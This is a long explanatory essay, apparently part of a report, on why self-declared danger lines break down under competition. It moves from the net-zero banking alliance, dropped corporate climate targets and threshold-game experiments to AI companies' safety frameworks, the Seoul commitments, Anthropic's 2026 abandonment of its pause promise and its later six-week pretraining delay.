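In 2022 some American banks threatened to leave the net-zero banking alliance over the legal risks of strict UN-backed targets for phasing out coal, oil and gas. US politicians later alleged that membership itself breached competition law, according to Reuters' *UN-backed net-zero banking alliance ceases operations* (2025). After Donald Trump won the 2024 election on a promise of more drilling, six major American banks quit, including JPMorgan Chase and Goldman Sachs. Canadian and Japanese lenders followed, TerraDaily reported.

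The alliance relaxed its rule on alignment with the Paris Agreement to make membership easier, according to Sustainable Investor's *Banking on climate action*, but banks kept leaving. The alliance paused its work in August 2025, and in October the remaining members voted to close it. ESG Dive (2025) reported that a similar group for asset managers had suspended its activities earlier that year, shortly after its largest member, BlackRock, left.

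The alliance had no way to penalize members for leaving, while those that stayed risked lawsuits and hostility from politicians. Each departure also made staying less attractive, because fewer members were left to share the criticism and more competitors were free to lend as they liked.

In Europe, where researchers could check, members did not boycott fossil fuels, although the American critics had treated membership as something close to a boycott. The alliance therefore broke up under legal and political pressure without having made its members give up a measurable amount of business, so its closure probably did little to raise emissions.

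Banks can still use the alliance's published guidance, and some keep their own targets. But the TPI Centre, a research group at the London School of Economics, found that none of the banks it assessed had committed to end all activities dedicated to new oil and gas fields and new coal capacity. Sixty-one percent had no policy to encourage their high-emitting clients to change, according to the centre's *Global banks stall on climate action despite net zero promises, report finds* (2025).

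### What became of companies' 2020 targets

Most corporate targets are for 2030 or 2050, so it is too early to judge them. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) looked instead at 1,041 companies with targets for 2020. Together these companies produced about 5% of world emissions. The researchers left out short-term targets and those covering only a small part of a company's emissions. The average target was a cut of 24%.

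Of the companies, 633 (61%) reported meeting their targets and 88 (9%) reported missing them. The other 320 (31%) stopped mentioning their targets without reporting the outcome. Finnair, Finland's national airline, was one of these, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). In 2020, its financial statements did not mention the old target. The airline had set two new ones, to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and reach net zero by 2045.

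Some companies dropped a target to adopt a tougher one, but many seem to have been hiding a failure. The researchers could work out the result from published figures when a company had promised to cut its total emissions, and 63% of the dropped targets of this kind would have failed. If the same was true of all 320 companies, about 290 of the 1,041 missed their targets, or 28% instead of 9%. The pandemic doesn't explain most of the disappearances, because only 15% of them happened in 2020. It probably helped some companies meet their targets by reducing business activity that year.

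Missing a target had almost no visible consequences for companies. Share prices didn't change significantly around the time the results came out. Press coverage didn't become more negative, environmental ratings generally didn't fall, and shareholders didn't propose more environmental resolutions. But when companies had announced the same targets, their ratings and press coverage improved.

One reason is that hardly anyone knew. Journalists covered only three of the 88 failures, and only 26 of the companies admitted the failure in their sustainability reports, so the lack of a reaction doesn't show that investors or the public wouldn't care. The three companies whose failures reached the press, FedEx, Kraft Heinz and the clothing maker Gildan, had all acknowledged them. FedEx's shares fell by 4.2% relative to expectations in the days around the news and Kraft Heinz's by 5.8%, and both companies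 faced environmental proposals from shareholders the next year. Two companies are too few to prove anything, since share prices often move that much for other reasons. But if the press coverage caused the losses, companies that kept quiet about their failures avoided losses that more honest companies suffered.

None of this shows whether the targets reduced emissions. The study compares companies that met their targets with companies that missed or dropped them, not with similar companies that had no targets. Companies with 2020 targets were also more valuable and had better environmental records than others that reported their emissions, so they might have made many of the same cuts anyway.

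### Which promises were kept

Companies met their targets more often where doing so was cheap. Success rates were highest in health care, finance, property and information technology, which burn relatively little fuel, and lowest in energy and materials (which includes steel and cement). Only two energy companies reported missing a target, but 39% of the sector's targets disappeared. Companies with more ambitious targets were not clearly more or less likely to report missing them.

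Press coverage also seems to have helped. Companies whose emissions received more coverage met their targets more often and dropped them less often, and companies in countries with a freer press did better too. But the coverage may not be the cause, since large, well-run companies may both attract more of it and find targets easier to meet.

In countries that required environmental disclosure or put a price on carbon, companies met their targets less often because more of the targets disappeared. Jiang, Kim and Lu suggest that a company under legal pressure may find dropping a target less damaging than missing it in public. Their other, less worrying explanation is that companies elsewhere may have reported successes that a closer check would disprove.

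Rich governments could not drop the $100 billion goal so quietly. It was a single figure with a deadline, developing countries asked about it at every summit, and the OECD had tracked it since 2015. When 2020 passed, everyone at the talks could learn that donors had fallen short, and donors reached the figure two years later. But the goal let them choose the cheapest way to meet it, and they relied heavily on loans and private money.

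## What theory and experiments say about danger lines

Scientists can measure whether the world has passed 2°C, just as everyone could see whether rich governments had reached the $100 billion goal. But nobody knows whether catastrophe begins at 2°C. Scott Barrett, an economist at Columbia University, thinks this uncertainty helps explain why governments agree on a danger line and then act as if they hadn't.

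Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, models countries that care only about their own costs and benefits. If they know exactly how much pollution triggers a catastrophe, and avoiding it is worth far more than it costs, each country has a selfish reason to do its share, because falling short would bring the disaster on itself too. Barrett writes that in this case "nature herself enforces an agreement". If nobody knows where the line is, one country's extra pollution only makes disaster slightly more likely, so each is tempted to leave the effort to others. Governments then have to change the incentives themselves, for example by restricting trade with countries that stay out.

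Nobody can rerun the climate talks with a better-known line, but researchers can do something similar in a laboratory.

### The chip game

In the experiment that Barrett and Dannenberg published in 2012, 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany played for real money in groups of ten. Each player had €11 to buy up to ten cheap poker chips at €0.10 each and up to ten costly ones at €1 each. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each of the ten players. The cheap chips stood for ordinary emissions cuts and the costly ones for removing carbon dioxide from the air, although nobody mentioned the climate to the students.

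Without a danger line, a player who buys a cheap chip pays 10 cents and gets back only 5, so a selfish player buys none, even though each chip returns 50 cents to the group. This is a prisoners' dilemma, in which each player gains by not buying cheap chips but all end up worse off than if everyone had bought them. A costly chip costs €1 and returns 50 cents in total, so it isn't worth buying even for the group.

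The danger line changes this by making every player lose €15 if the group buys fewer than 150 chips. The cheap chips come to only 100, so the group also needs 50 costly ones, or five from each player. A player who buys ten cheap chips and five costly ones spends €6 and gets back €7.50 from the group's 150 chips.

If nine players have done this and the tenth withholds one costly chip, she saves €1, but the group has only 149 chips and she loses €15. Withholding all 15 chips would save her €6 and cost her €15.75. She therefore does best by contributing her 15 chips, as long as she expects the others to contribute theirs.

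But if she expects the others to buy nothing, she can't reach 150 alone, so she should buy nothing either. Economists call this a coordination game. The players all prefer the safe outcome and only need confidence that the others will cooperate, which they can get by talking.

Now suppose the line could be anywhere from 100 to 200 with equal probability. A group with 150 chips has a 50% chance of being safe, and with 149 chips it has 49%. One percentage point of a €15 loss is worth €0.15, and a player who withholds a chip also gives up the €0.05 it would pay her. She saves €1 and loses about €0.20 in expectation, so she withholds it. Her nine partners also lose €0.20 each, for a total harm of €2. The group would do best to buy all 200 chips and be sure of safety, but each player does best by holding back, so the game is a prisoners' dilemma again.

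### What the students did

Before buying chips, each player proposed a total for the group and pledged a contribution, but neither was binding. Barrett and Dannenberg tested a known danger line and an unknown one, each with a fixed loss of €15 and with an uncertain loss of between €10 and €20.

| | Loss of €15, known line | Loss of €10–20, known line | Loss of €15, unknown line | Loss of €10–20, unknown line |
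|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average total proposed | 152 | 149 | 166 | 167 |
| Average total pledged | 147 | 144 | 158 | 155 |
| Average total bought | 151 | 156 | 77 | 80 |
| Groups that avoided the loss | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Of the 20 groups that knew where the line was, 18 avoided catastrophe, but none of the 20 groups facing an unknown line did. Sixteen of those 20 bought so few chips that the loss was certain, and the other four still faced a risk of at least 80%. A computerized wheel then chose the line, and all four had crossed it.

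Uncertainty about the size of the loss made no significant difference. Research that locates where a catastrophe starts may therefore do more for cooperation than research that narrows down how bad it would be, at least when people already agree that the catastrophe is worth avoiding.

Players who didn't know where the line was pledged more than those who did, but contributed about half as much. Between 75% and 82% of them gave less than they had pledged, compared with 2% of those who knew the line. In a questionnaire afterwards, many said they had used their proposals to get others to contribute. These groups had in effect declared their own line, averaging about 166 chips, and then ignored it. The experiment is therefore a fairly direct test of whether a declared limit can replace a known danger line, and here it couldn't. Governments have likewise pledged too little to meet their temperature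 goals and then fallen short of those pledges, though not necessarily for the same reason.

Even when a group knows the line, one defector can ruin the result for all ten members if the group aims for exactly the required amount. The two groups that failed despite knowing the line each had one member who gave far less than promised.

An earlier experiment with a known danger line had less encouraging results. Manfred Milinski and colleagues (2008) gave groups of six players €40 each and told them they had a 90% chance of losing whatever they had left unless they jointly paid in €120. Half of the ten groups failed. Barrett attributes this mainly to a ban on communication, and works out how a treaty would have helped. If all six sign a treaty to pay €20 each, they each keep €20. If one pulls out, the other five do best by paying €84 between them, so the sixth has to pay the missing €36 or risk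 losing everything. Either way, the sixth can expect to end up with about €4 instead of €20, so nobody gains by leaving.

### How well people need to know the line

No real danger line is known exactly, so it matters how much uncertainty people can tolerate. In the chip game, the smaller the range of possible lines, the more each chip reduces the risk. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, calculate the widest range at which a selfish player will still buy a costly chip:

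widest range = loss ÷ (price of a costly chip − its return to the buyer) = 15 ÷ (1 − 0.05) ≈ 15.8 chips

They then compared five ranges, with 100 students in each. The second column of the table shows the same arithmetic for a group that is on course to be safe.

| Where the line could be | Cost to a player of withholding one €1 chip | Groups certain to be safe | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
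|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.05 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

Cooperation broke down about where the formula predicts. At 145–155, all but six groups were certain to be safe, and those six each had at least a 30% chance of being safe. At 140–160, no group escaped. The results for a known line and for 100–200 exactly match the 2012 results, so the two papers seem to share those groups. Only the three ranges in between would then be new evidence.

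The tolerable range in the formula also grows with the loss, which gives some reason for hope. If crossing the line cost each player €95 instead of €15, a selfish player would have no reason to withhold a chip even with a range of 100–200. So an uncertain line need not prevent cooperation if the catastrophe is bad enough compared with the cost of avoiding it. Barrett and Dannenberg did not test a loss that large.

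But the laboratory range has a definite upper limit, which real dangers may lack. A group that knows the line is somewhere between 145 and 155 chips also knows that contributing 155 will make it safe, so it has a number to agree on. If the risk tails off gradually instead, no particular amount of effort is clearly enough, and Barrett's model predicts that coordination will usually collapse.

### Whether an uncertain line is better than none

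Even a line that fails to prevent catastrophe might make people try harder. In Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), *Negotiating to Avoid “Gradual” versus “Dangerous” Climate Change*, groups that faced no catastrophe bought 49 chips on average. Groups that faced one bought 77 when the danger line was somewhere between 100 and 200, and 151 when it was at 150. The last two figures again seem to come from the 2012 groups.

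The simplest version of Barrett's theory predicts that selfish players will buy nothing when the line is uncertain, just as when there is no line, so the extra 28 chips count against it. Most players facing the uncertain line bought either nothing or only their ten cheap chips, but about a quarter bought some costly ones, which hardly anyone did when there was no line. The extra chips did almost nothing to prevent the catastrophe. Nine of the ten groups still faced certain loss, and the tenth reduced its risk by only 7 percentage points.

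Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that governments were right to frame the 1992 treaty around "dangerous" climate change, and that this probably led to larger emissions cuts. That would support the view that the targets helped even though the world is missing its goals. But the experiment is only indirect evidence, because it compares people who know of a danger with people who face none. A declaration might have a similar effect if it tells governments about a danger they had overlooked, but it might have no effect if it repeats what they already know.

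### Warnings that arrive late

Scientists hope to detect signs that part of the climate system is about to tip, which would narrow the uncertainty as the danger gets closer. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested whether such a warning would help. They recruited 240 people at an Australian university to play a game in groups of six. Each player started with $40 and could pay $0, $2 or $4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund ended up below the danger line, everyone lost 90% of their remaining money.

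Groups that knew the line was $120 had a 90% chance of avoiding the loss. Groups that knew only that it was somewhere from $0 to $240 had a 42% chance. Other groups started with the same wide range and got a surprise warning halfway through that narrowed it. Those given a range of $84–156 had a 38% chance, and those given $108–132 had a 61% chance. With only ten groups in each condition, that improvement could be luck. There is stronger evidence that the narrower warning made people pay more in the second half of the game.

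Even then, most groups took a risk they could have avoided for $2 more per player. After the narrow warning, a total of $132, or $22 per player, would have guaranteed safety. Groups mostly aimed for $120, or $20 per player, which left a 50% risk. Only two of the ten groups reached $132.

Uncertainty reduced contributions by about 15% here, compared with half in the chip game, and groups still had a reasonable chance of escaping. Hurlstone and colleagues suggest that repeated rounds help, since players can see what others have done and respond. The range probably matters too, because when the line could be as low as $0, every dollar adds some safety, whereas players in the chip game got none until their group had more than 100 chips.

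A warning may also reveal that the danger is closer than anyone thought. Hurlstone, White and Newell, in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points* (2026), recruited 750 adults online to play a similar game in groups of five. Some groups first heard that the line was between 50 and 150 tokens, then learned halfway through that it was around 150. They contributed much more after the warning, and nearly all passed 100 tokens. But only 28% reached 150 after a moderately precise warning, and 36% after a very precise one. Neither result was clearly better than the 28% among groups that had faced a range of 100–200 from the start.

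These groups had little time left. Each player could contribute at most four tokens a round, so a group could add no more than 100 in the last five rounds. A group that had contributed 50 tokens by halfway would have needed the maximum from every player in every remaining round.

In the same experiment, groups that knew the line did not always reach it. Every group succeeded when the line was exactly 100 tokens, or half of the players' money, but only 64% did when it was exactly 150. With the line at 150, a player who contributed a fair share kept 10 of 40 tokens, while one who paid nothing and let the group fail kept 4, so success was worth much less than with the line at 100. This fits Barrett's condition that avoiding the catastrophe must be worth far more than it costs.

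### Does it help to grade each other's pledges?

Pledge and review relies on governments caring what others think of them. Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*, tested this with 195 students in groups of five. Each player had five cheap chips and 15 costly ones. If a group contributed 50 chips or fewer, each member was certain to lose €20. Above 50 chips, the risk of that loss fell steadily, reaching zero at 100. Players agreed on a group target, made individual pledges and contributed in two stages.

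In some groups, players also graded one another on the German school scale of 1 to 6. They did this after the pledges, between the two stages, or at the end. The grades did not affect anyone's earnings.

Groups with reviews set higher targets and pledges, but their contributions hardly changed when the review came after the pledges or between the two stages. Groups graded at the end did best, giving 19% more than groups without reviews and facing an average risk of catastrophe of 62% rather than 84%. That difference was just short of statistical significance. If it was real, it came from players expecting to be graded, because they had made every decision before they saw their grades.

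Part of the problem was that players gave better marks for bigger promises when they graded after the pledges, because they had nothing else to judge. When they graded halfway through, they counted only contributions, and at the end they marked people down for promising more than they gave. A government praised for announcing a target is being judged on its promise alone, as were the companies whose environmental ratings rose when they announced theirs.

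Groups that chose the maximum target of 100 gave 70 chips on average, while the others gave 59. But more cooperative groups may simply have chosen higher targets. One or two free riders were usually enough to make the rest of the group cut their contributions in the second stage, because they saw how little the free riders had given.

Reviews might work better outside the laboratory, where governments are identified by name instead of by a letter from A to E and have to face their own voters. They might also work worse, because governments make pledges in different forms that are hard to compare, whereas the students could see exactly what everyone had given.

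### Why fines are not enough

If criticism is too weak, another option is to fine those who break their word. Del Ponte, Masiliūnas and Lim (2025), in *Decentralized voluntary agreements do not reduce emissions in a climate change experiment*, tested this with 371 participants in Singapore, in groups of three. Players earned money by producing up to 40 units a round, but the more the group produced, the more likely each player was to lose that round's earnings in a disaster. Groups did best if each member produced about 19 units, while a selfish player would produce about 26.

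After three rounds with no agreement in place, some groups could pledge to limit their production. Players set their own limits, voted on the combined set, and then decided individually whether to join. In some of these groups, players who joined also paid a fine for each unit above their limit. The researchers set the fine high enough to bring production down to the best level if everyone joined and made an ambitious pledge.

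Neither pledges nor fines reduced average production, which was 23.5 units without an agreement, 23.6 with pledges and 24.0 with pledges and fines. Members kept their pledges 90% of the time without fines and 98% with them, but they did so by promising little. Only a third of pledges were below the player's previous production, and the share fell to less than a fifth with fines. Adding a contest for the best environmental reputation, in which the winner had a tree planted in their name, didn't reduce production either.

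A player could escape the fine by making an easy promise or staying out, and governments can do either under the Paris Agreement. An effective remedy therefore has to penalize staying out and stop members from making easy promises.

### Making it costly to stay out

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 deals with the first problem. It limits chlorofluorocarbons, ozone-destroying chemicals once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Its members restricted trade in these chemicals with countries outside the treaty. Barrett and Dannenberg argue that this gave each country a reason to join, as long as it expected enough others to join too.

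Suppose a country would save $100 million a year by staying out of such a treaty. If most of its trading partners are members, staying out might cost it $150 million in lost trade, so it joins. If only a few are members, it might lose $30 million, so it stays out. The trade restriction turns the prisoners' dilemma back into a coordination game, even if no one knows where the danger line is.

The method is harder to apply to carbon dioxide. Members of the ozone treaty could restrict trade in one group of chemicals at fairly low cost, but making almost anything releases some carbon dioxide, so a restriction broad enough to matter would cover much of world trade. Because the ozone treaty had an easier task, it is also hard to tell how much of its success came from enforcement, as with the Kigali Amendment.

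The economist William Nordhaus has proposed a climate club, a group of countries that cut their own emissions and impose a cost on imports from countries that don't. The club can't withhold a stable climate from outsiders, so it has to withhold something else, such as access to its members' markets or a share in a new technology. The threat of losing market access is strongest against countries that sell a lot to the club, and weaker against a country that burns its own coal to supply its own people.

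Technical standards can also make joining a treaty worthwhile. Barrett and Dannenberg give the example of MARPOL, a treaty that reduced oil releases from tankers by setting standards for the ships. As more countries adopt such a standard, each remaining country gains more by adopting it. Barrett and Dannenberg suggest that governments look for parts of the climate problem that work the same way, one gas or industry at a time.

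### One promise for everyone

The second problem is that members choose easy promises. Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021), in *Focusing climate negotiations on a uniform common commitment can promote cooperation*, compared three ways of negotiating, using groups of four players who differed in wealth and in how much they gained from cooperating. In the first, each player set their own pledge, as in Paris. In the second, the players had to agree unanimously on a tailored contribution for each member, roughly as the Kyoto negotiators tried to do. In the third, each player proposed a common minimum contribution, and the lowest proposal applied to all who took part.

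The third version changes what a selfish player should propose. Suppose every euro invested pays each of the four players 40 cents. A player who raises her own pledge by €1 gets back 40 cents and loses 60. But if hers is the lowest proposal for a common minimum, and the others each proposed at least €1 more, raising it by €1 makes all four players invest €1 more. She pays €1 and gets back €1.60. She also can't be bound to invest more than she proposed.

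| Investment as a share of the best possible level | Agreements enforced | Agreements not enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Individual pledges | 45% | 34% |
| Tailored contributions | 48% | 34% |
| One minimum for everyone | 83% | 52% |

A common minimum led to more investment without enforcement than the other two methods did with enforcement. Tailored contributions failed mostly because players couldn't agree on them. Only 43% of those negotiations produced a deal. When Schmidt and Ockenfels repeated the enforced version with identical players, tailored contributions did as well as the common minimum, because equal shares were then an obvious choice. A single number therefore seems most useful when the parties differ, as countries do.

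For the climate, Schmidt and Ockenfels suggest a minimum carbon price. Governments would then not have to divide the remaining emissions among themselves, a task the Paris negotiators avoided. But under a rule that adopts the lowest proposal, the least willing country sets the price, and among nearly 200 countries, one would probably propose a price close to zero. Schmidt and Ockenfels therefore favour starting with a club of large economies such as the United States, Europe, China and Japan. The club could then use border taxes and financial help to extend the price to other countries.

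### From students to governments

Barrett and Dannenberg's players were all German students who played for modest sums, and group members all had the same money and faced the same loss. In the chip game, they also made only one decision that counted. Other experiments have since relaxed most of these conditions. The 2026 study tested adults with an average age of 40. When the line was demanding, uncertainty still lowered the share of groups that reached it from 64% to 28%. With the easier line, uncertainty did not reduce contributions, which the study attributes to a narrower range than in earlier repeated games. The direction of the effect therefore looks fairly reliable, but the near-total collapse in the chip game seems to be an extreme case.

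Communication matters more when players are unequal. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an experiment by Alessandro Tavoni and others in which poor players had to pay the maximum in the first three rounds while rich players paid nothing. Once everyone could choose freely, the rich kept paying much less. Letting players announce pledges greatly improved their chances of success, because the rich could signal that they would make up the difference and the poor believed them. The danger line in that game was known, so the result doesn't show that pledges would help as much when the line is uncertain.

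Some differences between the laboratory and the world suggest that governments would do worse than the students. The students who decided how much to give suffered the loss themselves, within the hour, whereas a government that approves a coal plant leaves most of the damage to people in other countries and later decades. Other differences suggest that governments might do better, since they deal with each other for many years and on many subjects, and can trade a concession on one subject for a concession on another.

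In all of these games, players also share the same danger and gain nothing from being ahead of one another. A player who contributes less saves only a few euros, whereas an AI developer that carried on past a danger line when its rivals stopped might take over their business.

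## How AI companies have treated their own danger lines

Several AI developers have already declared danger lines for themselves, and competition has begun to test whether they will keep to them. Most did so in a safety framework, a published policy in which the company names dangerous capability levels and states what it will do when a model reaches them.

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published the first framework in September 2023. Anthropic (2026) describes it as a set of if-then commitments. If a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon, for example, the company would have to add stricter protections against misuse and theft. Theft matters because anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, can run it without the company's safeguards. If Anthropic couldn't add the protections in time, it was supposed to pause.

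### The Seoul promise

In May 2024, 16 organizations signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu. According to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025. Each framework had to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable unless the company reduced them. If a company couldn't keep the risks below its thresholds, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

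This commitment goes further than the Paris Agreement in one respect, because it names something valuable that the signatory will give up. But each company sets its own threshold, judges whether a model has crossed it, and decides whether the safeguards are good enough. Governments help set the thresholds only "as appropriate". The text contains no penalties, and a company may change its approach if it publicly explains why.

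In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund count 12 companies that had a safety framework by March 2026. Their count covers all companies, whether or not they signed in Seoul, so at least four of the original 16 signatories still had no framework a year after the deadline.

Chinese companies have mostly made separate promises. Seventeen of them, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments in December 2024. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) quotes passages from these commitments about testing models and fixing their flaws, but none about when to stop.

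### What companies could show for an earlier promise

Researchers have studied in more detail an older set of eight voluntary commitments, which 16 companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2024. These included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights and rewarding outsiders who report flaws. None of the eight set a line at which a company would stop.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. A company scored a point on a question only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that the answer was yes. Two researchers separately scored all 480 answers and agreed on 76%. The whole team settled the rest.

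The average score was 53%. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, came first with 83%, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13%. Every company reported what its models could do, which is also good advertising. Protecting the weights costs money and brings in no customers, and there the average was 17%, with 11 companies showing no evidence at all. (The study also gives this average as 22.9%, but that doesn't fit the scores of the individual companies.)

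The pattern resembles that of the corporate climate targets for 2020, which companies met more often where doing so was cheap. But a low score doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. A company may guard its model weights well but say little about how, because the details would help a thief. A high score can also be poor evidence that companies acted on a promise. The promise to label AI-made sound and images scored 92%, partly because half of the companies make no models that produce them and got the points automatically.

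The study also can't show what the companies would have done without the commitments. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, while the eight that signed two months later averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary business already fitted the commitments better. The Kyoto studies have the same selection problem, since the parties that sign are often those that have to change least.

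### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Pausing is much harder than publishing a test result, because rivals gain ground during a pause. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's first policy, which said that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safeguards fell behind.

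The policy had some effect before the company changed it. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its third level of protection, aimed mainly at people who might use its models to make chemical or biological weapons. It did so as a precaution, without being sure that its models had crossed the line. Anthropic says it developed better filters for both users' questions and the model's answers because of the policy. If so, the line bound the company a little, though Anthropic is judging its own record and describes the cost as reasonable.

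In the same month, Anthropic made that level easier to meet. According to the change history in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the security standard already excluded attacks by highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state, and the revision excluded attacks by all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that few employees could steal a model, and that the danger from biological weapons came from large numbers of users. That may well be right, but the company relaxed the standard just as it came into use.

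In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the promise to pause, mainly because of competition. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

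Anthropic also said that its lines had turned out to be unclear. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a line would persuade other companies and governments to act, but it couldn't convince them while it was unsure itself.

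AI developers face a worse uncertainty than the players in Barrett and Dannenberg's chip game, who didn't know where the danger line was but could count their chips. Developers don't know exactly where catastrophe begins, and they also can't measure precisely how close their own models are to it.

The higher safety levels also looked too demanding for one company to meet. Anthropic cites a report by the research organization RAND, which found that the strongest standard for protecting model weights from theft, even by the most capable governments, is "currently not possible".

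Besides dropping the pause, Anthropic removed its threshold for a model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Under the old policy, once a model reached that threshold, Anthropic had to explain how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The new policy keeps only a higher threshold, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one year.

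Anthropic has replaced its old commitments with a published list of safety goals, and it grades its own progress towards them. It also reports on the risks of its models every three to six months. It describes the goals as "nonbinding but publicly-declared". Most NDCs could fairly be described the same way, as governments also moved to nonbinding targets between Kyoto and Paris.

### What the critics said

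Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. Some concluded that no AI company's safety promises are worth anything.

Williams and Freund also disliked the change at first, because a pause would have sent governments a credible signal that the company thought the danger was serious. A company that reports an unacceptable risk and then justifies releasing the model anyway won't send the same signal. They also worried that other companies would use Anthropic's retreat as an excuse to weaken their own promises without publishing more in return.

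They became more positive after a closer look, mainly because they think the published goals and risk reports make Anthropic more open, though both still rely largely on the company's own word. Losing the promise to pause worried them less than it worried others, because they had already thought a pause unlikely and the old policy had an escape clause. In the 2023 version, this clause covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent protections. OpenAI added a similar clause to its framework in April 2025, saying that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and that it would announce any such change.

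The old rule also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a line, because the admission would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund conclude that it is better for the company to be honest about such pressures than to leave in place a promise it wouldn't keep. But they also say Anthropic had let people believe the commitment was firmer than it was.

Anthropic changed the policy before a model forced it to choose between pausing and breaking its promise, so nobody knows which it would have done. The company evidently didn't expect to keep the promise in that situation, or didn't think it should. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that a declared line will hold back competitors, because Anthropic had written the line itself and had made safety its main selling point.

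### Promising to stop if others do

Version 3.0 of the policy still contained promises to delay, but they depended on what rivals were doing. The promises applied to "highly capable" models, meaning those that could automate or greatly speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams. They did not cover the case in the last row of the table.

| Situation | What Anthropic promised |
|---|---|
| It has a clear lead | To delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until the lead is gone |
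| All competitors with such models can make a strong case that they have contained the risk | To delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A competitor with weak safeguards is close behind or ahead | No promise to delay |

The second promise could do some good if several companies made it. If two developers both promise to match any rival that can prove its models are safe, neither can gain by cutting corners while the other is careful. But the terms of the promise release both of them if a third company has a similar model and weak safeguards. In the pledge experiments, too, one free rider was often enough to make the students give less.

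Anthropic revised the policy three more times by the end of May, according to Anthropic's list of versions.

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which also says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing the whole field.

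The companies could also agree to pause together, but competition law can treat an agreement between rivals to hold back a product as an illegal restriction of output. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of prosecution may deter them even if it is unfounded. Anthropic asked regulators for guidance on this issue in 2024. Similar legal worries helped to break up the banks' net-zero alliance. Felstead suggests that lawmakers explicitly exempt work on safety.

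### A six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, nine months after Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced something close to a pause. He wrote that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The delay was at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic wanted a higher standard of security and alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend) than it had at the time.

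There are good reasons to take Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay seriously, starting with the fact that no law or published promise required it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so six weeks is a large part of a typical lead. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from improving its models to projects such as alignment.

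The less generous reading is based on the delay's small effect. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The figure is far below six weeks because only the training run has to wait, while Anthropic's other research continues.

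Outsiders also can't easily tell how much the delay set Anthropic back. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the next few weeks refining them anyway. Another, who defended the company, wrote that safety problems had also slowed OpenAI by about as much that autumn. If so, Anthropic lost less ground than Amodei's comparison suggests. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reported that the company's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement. Investors apparently didn't expect a serious loss, though share prices move for many reasons.

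The figure of two to three days measures only time and doesn't account for any gain in safety. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the next model could be safer even if dangerous capabilities arrive on almost the same date. Nobody outside the company has yet shown that the work achieved this.

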